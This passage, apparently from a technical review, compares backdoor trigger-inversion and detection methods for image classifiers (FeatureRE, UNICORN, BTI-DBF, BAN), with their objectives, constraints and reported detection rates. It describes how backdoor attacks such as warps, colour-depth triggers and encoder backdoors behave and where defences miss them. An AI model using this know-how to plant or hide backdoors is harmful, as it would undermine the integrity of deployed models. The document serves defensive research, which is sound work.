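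The defender also can't check whether an image exists that produces those features, a problem F was meant to solve in FeatureRE. A method that works on features alone needs another way to distinguish a planted trigger from the features the head uses to recognise a class.

Recovering trigger features instead of triggered pictures also limits how a defender can repair the network. A defender with triggered pictures and their correct labels can retrain the whole network, but one with only trigger features has no triggered input on which to retrain the earlier layers, and can only retrain the head or alter the suspect activations. Wang and colleagues, for example, flip the sign of the activations in FeatureRE's mask. Altering activations works only if the defender has found the right ones. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) compares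 several removal methods' estimates of the difference between clean and triggered activations with the real difference, which only a tester can measure, and reports that the two often agree poorly.

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that patterns that look nothing like the training trigger can reliably activate the same backdoor. Retraining on one recovered picture of the trigger may therefore not stop them all, but a repair aimed at the direction they share in feature space could in principle do so. Abad and colleagues find that direction by comparing clean pictures with triggered ones, so a defender who has only clean pictures would still need some form of inversion to estimate it.

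## Can one search cover every kind of image transformation?

FeatureRE has no formula for the image change. Its U-Net may alter a picture in any way that stays within the limits. UNICORN, which Wang and colleagues published a year later, uses a mask and pattern, as Neural Cleanse does, but applies them to a transformed version of the picture. The search must find the transformation as well as the mask and pattern.

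### A mask and a pattern in another space

UNICORN defines a triggered image as

F(x) = φ⁻¹( (1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ t )

The function φ converts an image into a different list of numbers, and φ⁻¹ converts the list back, so φ⁻¹(φ(x)) = x. Between these two steps, the trigger replaces some of the numbers or blends them with a pattern. Reese and colleagues describe every trigger as a substitution of elements in an input space.

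Wang and colleagues sort the eight attacks they test into pixel, signal, feature and numerical space. They define φ explicitly only for pixel space, which covers patch triggers. There, φ(x) = x and the definition becomes the Neural Cleanse formula. A suitable φ isn't hard to construct for the other kinds of trigger.

The contrast filter 1.2x − 0.1 pushes pixel values away from 0.5, while a mask can only pull them towards a pattern. A mask can still reproduce the filter if it is applied to φ(x) = 1/(x − 0.5) instead of x. Pushing x away from 0.5 pulls φ(x) towards 0, so a mask of 1/6 and a pattern of 0 have the same effect as the filter. φ is undefined at 0.5, but the filter doesn't change that value. For a pixel of 0.8, φ gives 1/0.3 = 3.33, the mask reduces this to 2.78, and φ⁻¹ returns 0.5 + 1/2.78 = 0.86, which matches the filter's output of 1.2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.86.

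For reduced colour levels, φ can split each colour value into the nearest permitted level and a remainder. With BppAttack's 32 levels, a value of 100 becomes 98.7 and 1.3. The trigger replaces the remainder with 0, and φ⁻¹ adds the two numbers to get 98.7. (This leaves out the dithering.)

A warp needs a different construction because it moves colours between positions. Let φ append a 0 to every ordinary picture, and let φ⁻¹ remove the appended number and apply the warp if that number is 1. In the four-pixel example, φ turns the row [0, 0, 1, 1] into [0, 0, 1, 1, 0]. The trigger changes the last number to 1, so φ⁻¹ shifts the row and returns [0, 0, 0, 1]. The mask covers only the appended number because φ⁻¹ contains the whole warp.

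### Two U-Nets and four constraints

A defender doesn't know which φ the attacker's trigger requires, so UNICORN learns one. A U-Net called P stands in for φ, and a second U-Net of the same design, Q, stands in for φ⁻¹. The candidate trigger is therefore

F(x) = Q( (1 − m) ⊙ P(x) + m ⊙ t )

Wang and colleagues chose neural networks because these can approximate a very wide range of functions. Q could therefore also learn to paint an aeroplane over every picture, so the search needs constraints.

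The reconstruction constraint requires Q(P(x)) to match x with an error below 0.01. Without it, Q could alter every picture by itself, and the mask and pattern would have no role.

The mask may cover at most 10% of the learned space. This limits changes to the image much less than a limit on pixels would, because a mask over one number can change the whole image, as in the warp example.

Wang and colleagues limit the visible change with structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. They require an SSIM above 0.85 between the original image x and the transformed image F(x). When they removed this constraint, the main content of the images became hard to make out.

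The last constraint, disentanglement, concerns the network's features. Like FeatureRE, UNICORN uses a feature mask, m′, to mark the activations that belong to the backdoor. It may cover 10% of the activations at the last convolutional layer. UNICORN takes these activations from a triggered picture F(x) and all the others from a different clean picture x′, and checks whether the head still gives the target label:

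L(dis) = L( B( m′ ⊙ A(F(x)) + (1 − m′) ⊙ A(x′) ), yₜ ) + ‖m′‖

The first term has to fall below 0.5. If L is the usual cross-entropy loss, that corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the target label.

The four-feature network from the discussion of FeatureRE illustrates what this test rejects. Its scores were a₁ + a₂ for the first class, a₂ + a₃ for the second and 2·a₄ for the target. Suppose the trigger gives a picture the features (3, 1, 0, 5), and x′ has the features (0, 2, 3, 0). Moving a₄ = 5 into x′ gives (0, 2, 3, 5), with scores of 2, 5 and 10, so the network still predicts the target. An adversarial change made for the first picture alone might produce (1, 1, 0, 1.5), which also gets the target label, with scores of 2, 1 and 3. But moving a₄ = 1.5 into x′ gives scores of 2, 5 and 3, so the network predicts the second class.

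FeatureRE averages the activations of many triggered pictures, pastes the average into another picture's activations, and limits how much the activations vary between triggered pictures. UNICORN pastes the activations of one triggered picture at a time and lets them differ between triggered pictures, provided they outweigh whatever else the other picture contains.

To support the idea, Wang and colleagues took a ResNet-18 with a patch backdoor and replaced the benign part of the triggered pictures' activations with values from 100 clean pictures. The attack still succeeded 95.32% of the time. They give no such figure for a filter or a warp. They also considered another sign of a backdoor, shortcuts in the connections between neurons. Extracting it took 373 seconds per network, compared with 0.36 seconds for the disentanglement loss, and the search would have had to repeat the extraction at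 every step.

Swapping activations between pictures doesn't by itself rule out ordinary class features, such as the aeroplane wings in the FeatureRE example. Ex-Ray, another method that Reese and colleagues describe, uses swaps to catch these false alarms by finding the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between pictures of two classes, also swap the network's predictions. If a recovered trigger acts on mostly the same neurons, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of ABS by 17% to 41%. UNICORN has no such comparison and depends on its other constraints to keep class features out.

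### The full objective

UNICORN adjusts P, Q, both masks and the pattern together to minimise

L( f(F(x)), yₜ ) + w₁·‖Q(P(x)) − x‖ + w₂·‖m‖ − w₃·SSIM(F(x), x) + w₄·L(dis)

SSIM has a minus sign because a higher score is better. The weights switch on and off during the search. While a constraint holds, its weight is 0, and while the search violates it, the weight takes a fixed value:

| Constraint | Default limit | Weight while violated |
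|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Below 0.01 | 200 |
| Mask size | Below 10% of the learned space | 10 |
| Structural similarity | Above 0.85 | 10 |
| Disentanglement | Loss below 0.5 | 1 |

Unlike Neural Cleanse, UNICORN does not penalize a 9% mask more than a 1% mask. It runs the search for every label and flags the network if any recovered trigger succeeds more than 90% of the time. The scan took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues suggest that K-arm's scheduler could shorten it.

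### How often the recovered triggers worked

Wang and colleagues tested eight attacks on eight networks trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, each with a different architecture or dataset.

| Trigger | Average success over the 11 networks | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97.7% | 92.5% |
| Blended pattern | 95.7% | 87.8% |
| Stripes (SIG) | 95.7% | 85.5% |
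| 1977 filter | 96.3% | 92.4% |
| Kelvin filter | 97.0% | 93.6% |
| Moon filter | 96.3% | 91.4% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 95.6% | 84.5% |
| Fewer colour levels (BppAttack) | 93.9% | 82.3% |

UNICORN reports an overall average of 95.6%. This is the mean of its four spaces' averages, so WaNet and BppAttack, each the only attack in its space, count three times as much as any other attack. The plain average of the 88 results is 96.0%. Five of the 88 are below 90%, and UNICORN's own rule would not flag a backdoored network that scored that low.

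In detection tests on the same networks as the patch searches, UNICORN flagged 19 of the 20 networks with a patch trigger, all 20 with the 1977 filter and 18 of the 20 with the WaNet warp. It also flagged one of the 20 clean networks each time. Its accuracies were therefore 95%, 97.5% and 92.5%, whereas the patch searches reached at most 72.5% on the filter and the warp.

UNICORN has little or no advantage over FeatureRE on these triggers. Wang and colleagues did not compare the two directly, but they had tested FeatureRE a year earlier with the same dataset, architecture, number of networks and number of clean images. Across patches, filters and WaNet, FeatureRE flagged 56 of 60 backdoored networks and UNICORN flagged 57. The two papers trained their networks separately, so a difference of one network is not evidence that either method is better.

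The UNICORN paper reports no tests on the input-aware attack or ISSBA's hidden code. Both fit the definition, since φ⁻¹ could contain the attacker's generator or encoder, but the search might not be able to find them from 100 pictures. FeatureRE was tested on both, so UNICORN's claim to be the more general method is supported more by its definition than by its experiments.

Wang and colleagues also tried UNICORN on a self-supervised encoder, a network that learns from unlabelled data to turn pictures into features. Users then train classifiers on those features, so a backdoor in the encoder can pass into the classifiers. The attack, BadEncoder, alters a clean encoder so that triggered pictures get features similar to those of reference pictures from the attacker's target class. Because an encoder outputs no class scores, Wang and colleagues gave UNICORN one reference picture per target class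 and had it maximise the similarity between the features of triggered pictures and those of the reference picture.

The recovered triggers then succeeded on 97.0% of pictures in classifiers built on the encoder, compared with 97.9% for the attacker's own. But the trigger was a white square, which a mask over pixels can express, so the test doesn't show whether a learned φ helps with encoders. Wang and colleagues also used the attacker's target classes (aeroplane, truck and horse) and reported no result for a clean encoder. A real defender would have to guess which classes to try and know how often the search succeeds on an encoder with no backdoor.

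#### Success and resemblance

*Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023) distinguishes between a successful recovered trigger, which has a high attack success rate, and a faithful one, which is close to the attacker's, for example in appearance. UNICORN did well on both measures with a patch trigger. On an ImageNet network, it recovered a yellow mark in the upper right corner, where the planted one was. For the filters, the warp and the reduced colour levels, it recovered changes spread over the whole image.

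Wang and colleagues also compared the activations that the real and recovered triggers produce, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. On an EfficientNet-B0 network, the similarity was 0.88 for the patch, 0.80 for WaNet, 0.72 for the 1977 filter and 0.69 for BppAttack. Yet the recovered BppAttack trigger worked on 95.9% of pictures, compared with 85.9% for WaNet. A high success rate is therefore a poor measure of how closely the recovered trigger matches the attacker's. The similarities are also hard to judge, because the paper gives no figure for an adversarial change unrelated to the backdoor.

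### Does the definition exclude anything?

The appended number works for any trigger, not just a warp. Suppose φ appends a 0 to the picture, the trigger changes that 0 to 1, and φ⁻¹ makes whatever change the attacker wants when that number is 1. The condition φ⁻¹(φ(x)) = x still holds because ordinary pictures carry a 0. If the learned space has no spare number, φ can make room, for example by packing two 8-bit colour values into one number. The attacker's change could be a warp, a hidden code, an adversarial example computed for each picture, or the replacement of every picture with a photograph of an aeroplane.

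Wang and colleagues call φ invertible, but they only require φ⁻¹ to undo φ on ordinary pictures. The trigger can produce numbers that no ordinary picture would, and φ⁻¹ may do anything with those. If φ also had to undo φ⁻¹ on every list of numbers, the definition would exclude some triggers, such as a mirror flip. Flipping a picture twice restores it, but applying a mask and pattern twice only moves the numbers closer to the pattern.

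The definition can describe every trigger, but it doesn't help distinguish a trigger from an ordinary adversarial change. The constraints have to do that, and how well they do it depends heavily on their settings. When Xu and colleagues ran UNICORN with its default settings for their BAN tests, the recovered triggers fooled every network, including the clean ones. They had to change several settings before the method was useful, including setting the mask size to 0.01.

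### Why a constraint can raise the success rate

Wang and colleagues removed the disentanglement constraint in a test on EfficientNet-B0 and CIFAR-10. The average success rate fell from about 94% to 65%.

| Trigger | With the constraint | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.0% | 68.1% |
| Blended pattern | 97.9% | 64.6% |
| Stripes (SIG) | 96.0% | 68.8% |
| 1977 filter | 92.4% | 63.2% |
| Kelvin filter | 95.5% | 55.4% |
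| Moon filter | 91.4% | 70.5% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 85.9% | 58.8% |
| Fewer colour levels (BppAttack) | 95.9% | 70.5% |

A constraint only removes candidate triggers, so it cannot lower the best loss achievable on the defender's pictures. The improvement may instead come from easier optimisation, if the constraint guides the search to good triggers that it would otherwise miss. It may also come from better generalisation, because Wang and colleagues measured success on new pictures, and a search without the constraint may find changes that work only on the pictures it used.

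The evidence, all of it indirect, suggests that the transformation the search finds also works on new pictures. Two U-Nets have many adjustable weights, and the defender has only 100 pictures. Small adversarial changes exist for almost any picture, so the search can very likely fool the network on those 100. If it does so with changes fitted to individual pictures, those changes would often fail on new ones. The disentanglement constraint discourages this by combining each triggered picture with the activations of others. With 100 pictures, the search has to satisfy the constraint for 9,900 such pairs.

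The patch result suggests the same thing. The Neural Cleanse formula is a special case of UNICORN's definition, so the extra freedom of the U-Nets can't make the best available patch worse. Yet UNICORN without the constraint succeeded on only 68.1% of new pictures, while Neural Cleanse reached 92.4% in the ResNet-18 tests. Giving a search more freedom with the same few pictures commonly leads to overfitting. However, the two tests also differed in architecture and in the other limits on the search.

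On the 1977 filter, UNICORN and Neural Cleanse did about equally well without the constraint, but adding it raised UNICORN's success rate by 29 percentage points and Neural Cleanse's by only 7. Overfitting could explain the difference, since Neural Cleanse uses a single mask and pattern for every picture and so has less room to overfit. But the results fit equally well with Wang and colleagues' view that the Neural Cleanse formula is the obstacle.

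The number of clean pictures also matters, at least for some triggers. For BppAttack, the similarity between the real and recovered triggers' activations was 0.56 with two pictures per class, 0.60 with five, 0.69 with ten and 0.68 with fifty, so ten per class seems to be enough with the constraint in place. Wang and colleagues didn't repeat this test without the constraint. If overfitting is the problem, more pictures should make up for much of the benefit lost by removing it.

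Optimisation may still be part of the problem. It is a known difficulty even for patches, and Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022) tried to improve it in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*. One of UNICORN's results also suggests that the search can miss a good solution. A 3 × 3 patch covers 0.9% of a CIFAR-10 picture, so a mask limited to 1% of the space could hold the attacker's exact patch if φ left the picture unchanged. But with that limit, the similarity fell from 0.88 to 0.46. Wang and colleagues give no success rate for this setting, so the search may have got stuck, or it may have found a different trigger that worked just as well.

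With all the constraints in place, the optimisation seems to run well. The losses fell smoothly in the one example that Wang and colleagues plot, a network with the 1977 filter, and in the BAN tests the default search was, if anything, too powerful. For the search without disentanglement, Wang and colleagues plot no losses and report the success rate only on new pictures. A rate close to 100% on the 100 pictures used in the search would mean that it overfits, while a rate close to 65% would mean that it fails to find a good trigger at all.

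## Can the benign features be identified first and the backdoor found in what remains?

FeatureRE and UNICORN look for the backdoor features directly. Because the defender has never seen a triggered picture, both methods have to assume something about those features, such as how many there are. BTI-DBF (backdoor trigger inversion via decoupling benign features), by Xu, Huang and colleagues, first uses clean, correctly labelled pictures to identify the features the network needs to classify ordinary pictures, then looks for the backdoor in the remaining features.

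### Splitting the features

The first step learns a feature mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for each activation at the last convolutional layer. In FeatureRE, a value near 1 marks an activation as part of the backdoor. In BTI-DBF, it marks the activation as benign. The search is

minimise over m:  average of [ L( B(m ⊙ A(x)), y ) − L( B((1 − m) ⊙ A(x)), y ) ]

where x is a clean picture and y its true label. The first loss is small when the head can find the true class from the kept features alone. The second has a minus sign, so the search tries to make it large. The head should get the class wrong when it receives only the remaining features, which this section calls the remainder.

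In the earlier four-feature network, the scores are a₁ + a₂, a₂ + a₃ and, for the target class, 2·a₄. Suppose a clean picture of the first class has features (3, 1, 0, 0.5). The mask (1, 1, 1, 0) keeps (3, 1, 0, 0), which gives scores of 4, 1 and 0, so the network classifies the picture correctly. The remainder is (0, 0, 0, 0.5), which gives scores of 0, 0 and 1, so the network wrongly picks the target class.

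Unlike FeatureRE and UNICORN, BTI-DBF does not limit the size of its feature mask. Xu, Huang and colleagues present this as an advantage because the defender need not guess what share of the features belongs to the backdoor. They write in *Author Response (Reviewer pvdL)* that they assume only that backdoor features can be separated from benign ones. The mask can take values between 0 and 1, so an activation can belong partly to each group.

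One reviewer doubted even that assumption, arguing that benign and backdoor features may not separate in a compact network or when the trigger covers the whole picture, as a chessboard pattern does. Xu, Huang and colleagues responded by repairing a network backdoored with a chessboard trigger, after which the trigger worked on at most 2.07% of pictures. This tested the whole defence, so it doesn't show that the mask separated the features.

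A more basic difficulty is that clean pictures contain no trigger. If a₄ were exactly 0 on every clean picture, multiplying it by any mask value would still give 0. The mask value would then affect neither loss, and the search could not determine which group a₄ belongs to. In the published procedure every mask value starts at 0, so a feature that is 0 on all clean pictures would stay in the remainder. This would put a₄ in the right group, but only because of the starting value.

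### Moving what remains

The second step fixes the mask and trains a trigger generator F, again a U-Net:

minimise over F:  average of [ ‖m ⊙ (A(F(x)) − A(x))‖ − ‖(1 − m) ⊙ (A(F(x)) − A(x))‖ ]

The first term measures how much the generator changes the benign features, and the second measures how much it changes the remaining features. The generator is trained to keep the first small and make the second as large as possible. Its output F(x) must also stay within a distance τ of the original image x, where τ is 0.3 by default. When F(x) exceeds that limit, the training step leaves out both feature terms and only reduces the distance between F(x) and x.

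In the example, a generator that changes the features from (3, 1, 0, 0.5) to (3, 1, 0, 5) leaves the benign features unchanged and moves the remainder by 4.5, so the objective is −4.5. The scores become 4, 1 and 10, and the network predicts the target class. Raising a₁ by 4.5 instead would give an objective of +4.5.

Neither objective includes the target label, since the first step uses the true labels of the clean pictures and the second uses no labels. The defender therefore trains one generator, runs the generated pictures through the network, and takes the most common prediction as the target, without scanning the labels one by one.

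However, the second objective rewards any large change in the remaining features, whether or not a backdoor causes it. *REFINE*, which shares three authors with BTI-DBF, warns that inversion methods often find "pseudo-triggers". These usually come from the network's general weakness to adversarial changes, and training on them may damage benign features while leaving the backdoor largely intact.

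### How often BTI-DBF found the target label

The table gives the target-label identification rates that Xu, Huang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, with 50 trials per attack. They also ran the second step without the feature split.

| Trigger | BTI-DBF | BTI-DBF without the split | UNICORN | FeatureRE | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 68% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Blended pattern | 100% | 42% | 96% | 92% | 100% |
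| Clean-label patch | 100% | 58% | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 100% | 24% | 86% | 18% | 16% |
| Input-aware | 100% | 22% | 18% | 22% | 18% |
| Fewer colour levels (BppAttack) | 98% | 44% | 34% | 16% | 16% |

The other methods did well on fixed patterns and mostly failed on the rest, while BTI-DBF missed one trial in 300.

FeatureRE's results are surprisingly poor. In its own tests it flagged 18 of 20 networks with a warping backdoor, but here its triggers identified the right target label in only 18% of trials. A method that flags a network because it found the backdoor should usually name the target too, even though these are different tasks. A reviewer asked Xu, Huang and colleagues to check UNICORN's low numbers for a similar reason. They correctly replied that identification rate and attack success are different measures, but that doesn't explain the gap.

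BTI-DBF's rate was between 94% and 100% on traffic signs and on a 100-class ImageNet subset. On three other architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the lowest was 88%, for a vision transformer with a warp backdoor.

The choice of layer mattered much more. For the input-aware attack, the rate was 100% when A ended at the last convolutional layer, but 16%, 8% and 32% when it ended at the 15th, 13th and 11th. For the patch, the rate was at least 94% at all four layers. Xu, Huang and colleagues suggest that networks need more layers to memorise complicated triggers. FeatureRE also did best at the last layer.

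#### What the ablation shows

Xu, Huang and colleagues remove the feature split by setting the whole mask to 0. The generator is then trained to move every feature as far as possible, and the identification rate falls to between 22% and 68%, so holding some features still is important.

The test doesn't show that the learned mask holds the right features. That would require a comparison with a random mask that keeps the same number of features, which the paper doesn't report. The two measures of quality also gave conflicting results for the blended pattern. Without the split, the identification rate fell from 100% to 42%, but the recovered pictures were slightly closer to the real triggered ones in feature space (1.53, compared with 1.79).

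#### How long it takes

Xu, Huang and colleagues report that BTI-DBF takes about 60 seconds per CIFAR-10 network on one graphics card, more than 20 times as fast as UNICORN. The instructions for their code include a separate pretraining script to run before the inversion, but don't specify whether the 60 seconds cover it. Xu, Liu and colleagues timed BTI-DBF for their BAN paper at 77 seconds on CIFAR-10 and, without pretraining, 97 minutes on a 200-class ImageNet subset. BTI-DBF saves a lot of time by not scanning over labels, but it is still slow on large images.

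### A mask full of ones

Xu, Huang and colleagues count the lack of a limit on the mask's size as an advantage, but Xu, Liu and colleagues consider it a flaw. If every mask value is 1, the head receives all the features as usual and the first loss is small. The remainder then contains no features, so the second loss is fairly large. The search can therefore reach a good score without separating any features.

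A full mask would also make the second step fail. The term that rewards movement in the remainder would always be zero, so the best generator would return every picture unchanged.

Masks on real networks come close to this. A full mask on ResNet-18 sums to 8,192. On a network with a patch backdoor, the mask summed to 8,054, which left a remainder of only 138. Xu, Liu and colleagues add a size penalty to the first step:

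minimise over m:  average of [ L( B(m ⊙ A(x)), y ) − L( B((1 − m) ⊙ A(x)), y ) ] + λ·|m|

With λ = 0.75, the mask on the same network summed to 2,259. The repaired method is called BTI-DBF*, and its second step is unchanged.

Xu, Liu and colleagues compared the two versions on 20 ResNet-18 networks per attack. The mask sizes in the table come from a separate analysis, apparently of one network per attack.

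| Trigger | Mask size without penalty | Mask size with penalty | Flagged by BTI-DBF | Flagged by BTI-DBF* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8,054 | 2,259 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Blended pattern | 8,118 | 2,085 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 7,703 | 7,401 | 7 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Input-aware | 7,895 | 7,899 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Fewer colour levels (BppAttack) | 7,260 | 7,148 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

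Neither version flagged any of the 20 clean networks.

The first two rows fit the explanation well, since the penalty shrank the mask by about three quarters and detection went from poor to nearly perfect. The warp is harder to explain, because its mask shrank by only 4% while the number of flagged networks rose from 7 to 18. The input-aware mask was 96% full with or without the penalty, yet the original method flagged 19 of 20 networks, so a nearly full mask evidently does not prevent detection. This may be because the few features left over include those that are inactive on clean pictures, and a trigger might act on these.

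The penalty also failed to produce the intended split on the patch network. The remaining features were supposed to give wrong answers, but the loss was 0.26 on them and 0.21 on the kept features, so the head could classify clean pictures about equally well from either group. BTI-DBF* still flagged 18 of the 20 patch networks, perhaps only because the generator had more features to move.

These results also conflict with the original ones. Xu, Huang and colleagues identified the target every time for the patch, the blend and the warp, while Xu, Liu and colleagues, using the same method, flagged only 12 of 60 networks with these backdoors. Each group trained its own networks, and the two used different patches and blend ratios and measured different things. But the higher blend ratio in the second test (0.2, compared with 0.1) should have made the blend easier to find.

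On larger datasets the repair helped less consistently. Xu, Liu and colleagues tested ten networks per attack on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small pictures. BTI-DBF* flagged 6 of the warp backdoors, compared with 4 for BTI-DBF, but 8 of the input-aware ones, compared with 9. On their ImageNet subset, BTI-DBF* flagged 9 warp backdoors instead of 6, and false alarms fell from 3 of 10 clean networks to none.

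The penalty's weight needs careful tuning. In an example on CIFAR-10, raising λ from 0 to 0.7 hardly changed the mask, which still summed to 7,898. At 0.8 it collapsed to 597, and at 0.9 to 22. The default of 0.75 lies inside that jump, so quite small differences between networks could decide whether the mask stays nearly full or collapses. (λ presumably multiplies a scaled-down version of the sum, since a penalty in the thousands would swamp two losses of about 2.)

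### Disturbing the weights to wake the backdoor

BAN, the method that Xu, Liu and colleagues propose themselves, keeps the penalised mask but replaces the generator with noise on the network's weights. They call it adversarial neuron noise because they choose it to do as much damage as possible:

maximise over δ and ξ:  L( f(x; (1 + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b), y )

Here w is the weights and b is the constants each neuron adds. The noise scales each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its constant by 1 + ξ. On CIFAR-10, neither can change by more than 30%. The search starts from random noise and takes 30 steps, each increasing the loss on clean pictures.

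Xu, Liu and colleagues expect the noise to make a clean network misclassify pictures into many different wrong classes. In a backdoored network, they expect many of the errors to fall in the target class, because some neurons link the trigger to the target label and disturbing them is an efficient way to raise the loss.

The noise may also solve the problem of silent features. Suppose a neuron's weighted inputs add up to 2.8 and its constant is −3. The total is −0.2, and networks like ResNet-18 turn negative totals into 0, so the neuron is silent. If the noise increases the weights by 30% and shrinks the constant by 30%, the total becomes 3.64 − 2.1 = 1.54, and the neuron is active even though the picture has no trigger.

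Noise alone gave results that varied a lot from run to run, which Xu, Liu and colleagues attribute to the random start. They therefore combine it with the mask:

1. Find the noise that most increases the loss on clean pictures.
2. Learn the mask m on the undisturbed network, with the size penalty.
3. Run clean pictures through the disturbed layers, and give the head only the remainder, (1 − m) ⊙ A(x).
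4. Flag the network if the predictions concentrate on one label.

For an all-to-all backdoor, the defender examines the predictions for each true class separately. Like BTI-DBF, BAN doesn't scan the labels. It took 56 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 19 minutes on the ImageNet subset. In the comparison above, it flagged 98 of the 100 backdoored ResNet-18 networks and none of the clean ones.

BAN decides whether a model is backdoored and identifies a suspected target label, but it produces neither a trigger generator nor a triggered image. It uses part of an inversion method only for detection, so a defender who wants to know what the trigger looks like still needs a method such as BTI-DBF*.

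### What does a high loss on the remainder show?

Xu, Liu and colleagues use the loss on the remainder, which they call the negative feature loss or backdoor feature loss, to measure how prominent the backdoor features are. It was high for the warp, the input-aware attack and BppAttack, and low for the patch and the blend once they had penalised the mask. They conclude that the first three attacks leave strong traces in feature space, and that methods such as FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF depend too heavily on such traces, which would explain why these methods sometimes miss a simple patch.

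A loss is high only relative to some baseline. The cross-entropy loss for a picture is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives the true class. A blind guess among ten classes gives each a probability of 0.1, so the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. An empty remainder would produce roughly that loss in any network, with or without a backdoor.

The next table compares the published losses with this baseline. The second and fourth columns are calculated from the published mask sizes and losses. The last column is e^(−loss), a kind of average of the probability assigned to the true class. Blind guessing gives 10%.

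| Network | Share of features in the remainder | Loss on the remainder | Average probability of the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, with penalty | 72% | 0.26 | 77% |
| Blended pattern, with penalty | 75% | 0.20 | 82% |
| Patch, without penalty | 2% | 2.17 | 11% |
| Warp, with penalty | 10% | 2.34 | 10% |
| Warp, without penalty | 6% | 2.39 | 9% |
| Input-aware, with or without penalty | 4% | 2.25 | 11% |
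| BppAttack, with penalty | 13% | 2.80 | 6% |

For the warp and input-aware attacks, the loss is almost exactly the 2.30 that a uniform guess over ten classes would give. The input-aware loss is slightly lower, so on average the remainder still favours the true class a little. The warp losses are slightly higher, but an uneven guess that ignores the image would also give a loss above 2.30. For example, if the head's constants gave one class a probability of 25% and split the rest equally among the others, the average loss over ten equally common classes would be 2.38. Both results could therefore occur without any backdoor features in the remainder.

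Xu, Liu and colleagues make the same argument about the patch. They attribute its loss of 2.17 without the penalty to the number of zeros in 1 − m, not to backdoor features. They don't apply this reasoning to the input-aware network, although its remainder is also very small.

The size penalty gives their interpretation some support, because it shrank the mask for the patch and the blend but hardly at all for the other three attacks. In clean networks the remainder apparently stays informative too, since restricting the disturbed network to the remainder did not reduce accuracy. Something about the other three attacks therefore keeps the mask nearly full, possibly strong backdoor features or the way the attackers train. The warp, input-aware and BppAttack attackers control the training process, while the patch and the blend only require poisoned data. Training a clean network with the same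 procedures, minus the trigger, would help to tell these explanations apart.

BppAttack is better evidence for prominent features. Its loss of 2.80 is well above 2.30, and a fixed guess would have to give one class a probability of about 57% to reach that loss. The loss for a patch also rises with the share of poisoned training pictures, from 0.17 at 1% to 2.06 at 10% and 4.27 at 50%. The largest of these losses show a pull towards wrong classes, but at 50% more than half of the training labels were the target label, so the network may favour that label even without trigger features.

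A loss near 2.30 doesn't rule out backdoor features in the remainder either. If a₄, which is the whole backdoor, is inactive on clean pictures, a remainder containing only a₄ gives the head no more information about those pictures than an empty remainder would.

In a small test in the BAN paper, predicted labels separated a clean network from a backdoored one much more clearly than the loss did. Xu, Liu and colleagues trained two simple four-layer networks, one clean and one with a patch backdoor. The loss on the remainder was 2.29 for the clean network and 2.34 for the backdoored one. But when they applied the full BAN procedure to 5,000 images, the clean network assigned 419 of them to the target label and the backdoored network assigned 3,607.

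Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025), four of the five researchers behind BAN, nevertheless use the loss in the same way in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*. They compute it for a wider range of attacks, with λ = 0.72, and again conclude that the warp, the input-aware attack and BppAttack have prominent backdoor features. They compare the loss on the remainder with the loss on the kept features, but not with the loss a blind guess would give.

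A researcher who planted the backdoor could test whether the remaining features contain it by adding the real trigger to clean pictures, giving the head only those features, and counting how often it predicts the target label. If they contain the backdoor, the head should predict the target label for most of the pictures. A random selection of the same number of features should rarely have that effect. A defender doesn't have the trigger, but could still count the labels the head predicts from the remaining features of clean pictures and compare them with the label it predicts when every feature is 0.

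## How do the methods compare when other researchers test them?

Most of the detection rates so far come from the people who designed the method. Researchers who propose a new method usually run older ones for comparison. These comparisons are the closest thing to independent tests, although the testers have a rival method to promote. Two of them cover both FeatureRE and UNICORN in detail, one by Xu, Huang and colleagues for BTI-DBF and one by Xu, Liu and colleagues for BAN.

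The table compares other researchers' results with those of the methods' designers, all for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The BTI-DBF column shows how often the method identified the target label, which guessing would get right about 10% of the time. The other two columns give the number of flagged networks.

| Method and networks | Designers' own test | BTI-DBF test | BAN test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureRE, patch | 20 of 20 | 82% | 14 of 20 |
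| FeatureRE, warp (WaNet) | 18 of 20 | 18% | 15 of 20 |
| FeatureRE, input-aware | 19 of 20 | 22% | 15 of 20 |
| FeatureRE, clean | 1 of 20 | – | 2 of 20 |
| UNICORN, patch | 19 of 20 | 100% | 18 of 20 |
| UNICORN, warp (WaNet) | 18 of 20 | 86% | 20 of 20 |
| UNICORN, input-aware | – | 18% | 11 of 20 |
| UNICORN, clean | 1 of 20 | – | 6 of 20 |

FeatureRE did worse in both later tests than in its designers' own tests. Across the three triggers, it flagged 57 of 60 backdoored networks in its designers' tests and 44 of 60 in the BAN test, a difference too large to be due to chance. UNICORN kept its detection rate on patches and warps in the BAN test but raised more false alarms. It did poorly on the input-aware attack, which its designers had not reported results for.

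UNICORN's 86% on the warp also didn't carry over to larger datasets. Xu, Huang and colleagues measured 34% on traffic signs and 28% on their 100-class ImageNet subset. Those scores are well above the 2% and 1% or so expected from guessing, but too low for a defender to rely on. On the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, all five older methods in their test scored between 16% and 24%, and it made little difference whether a method searched over pixels or features.

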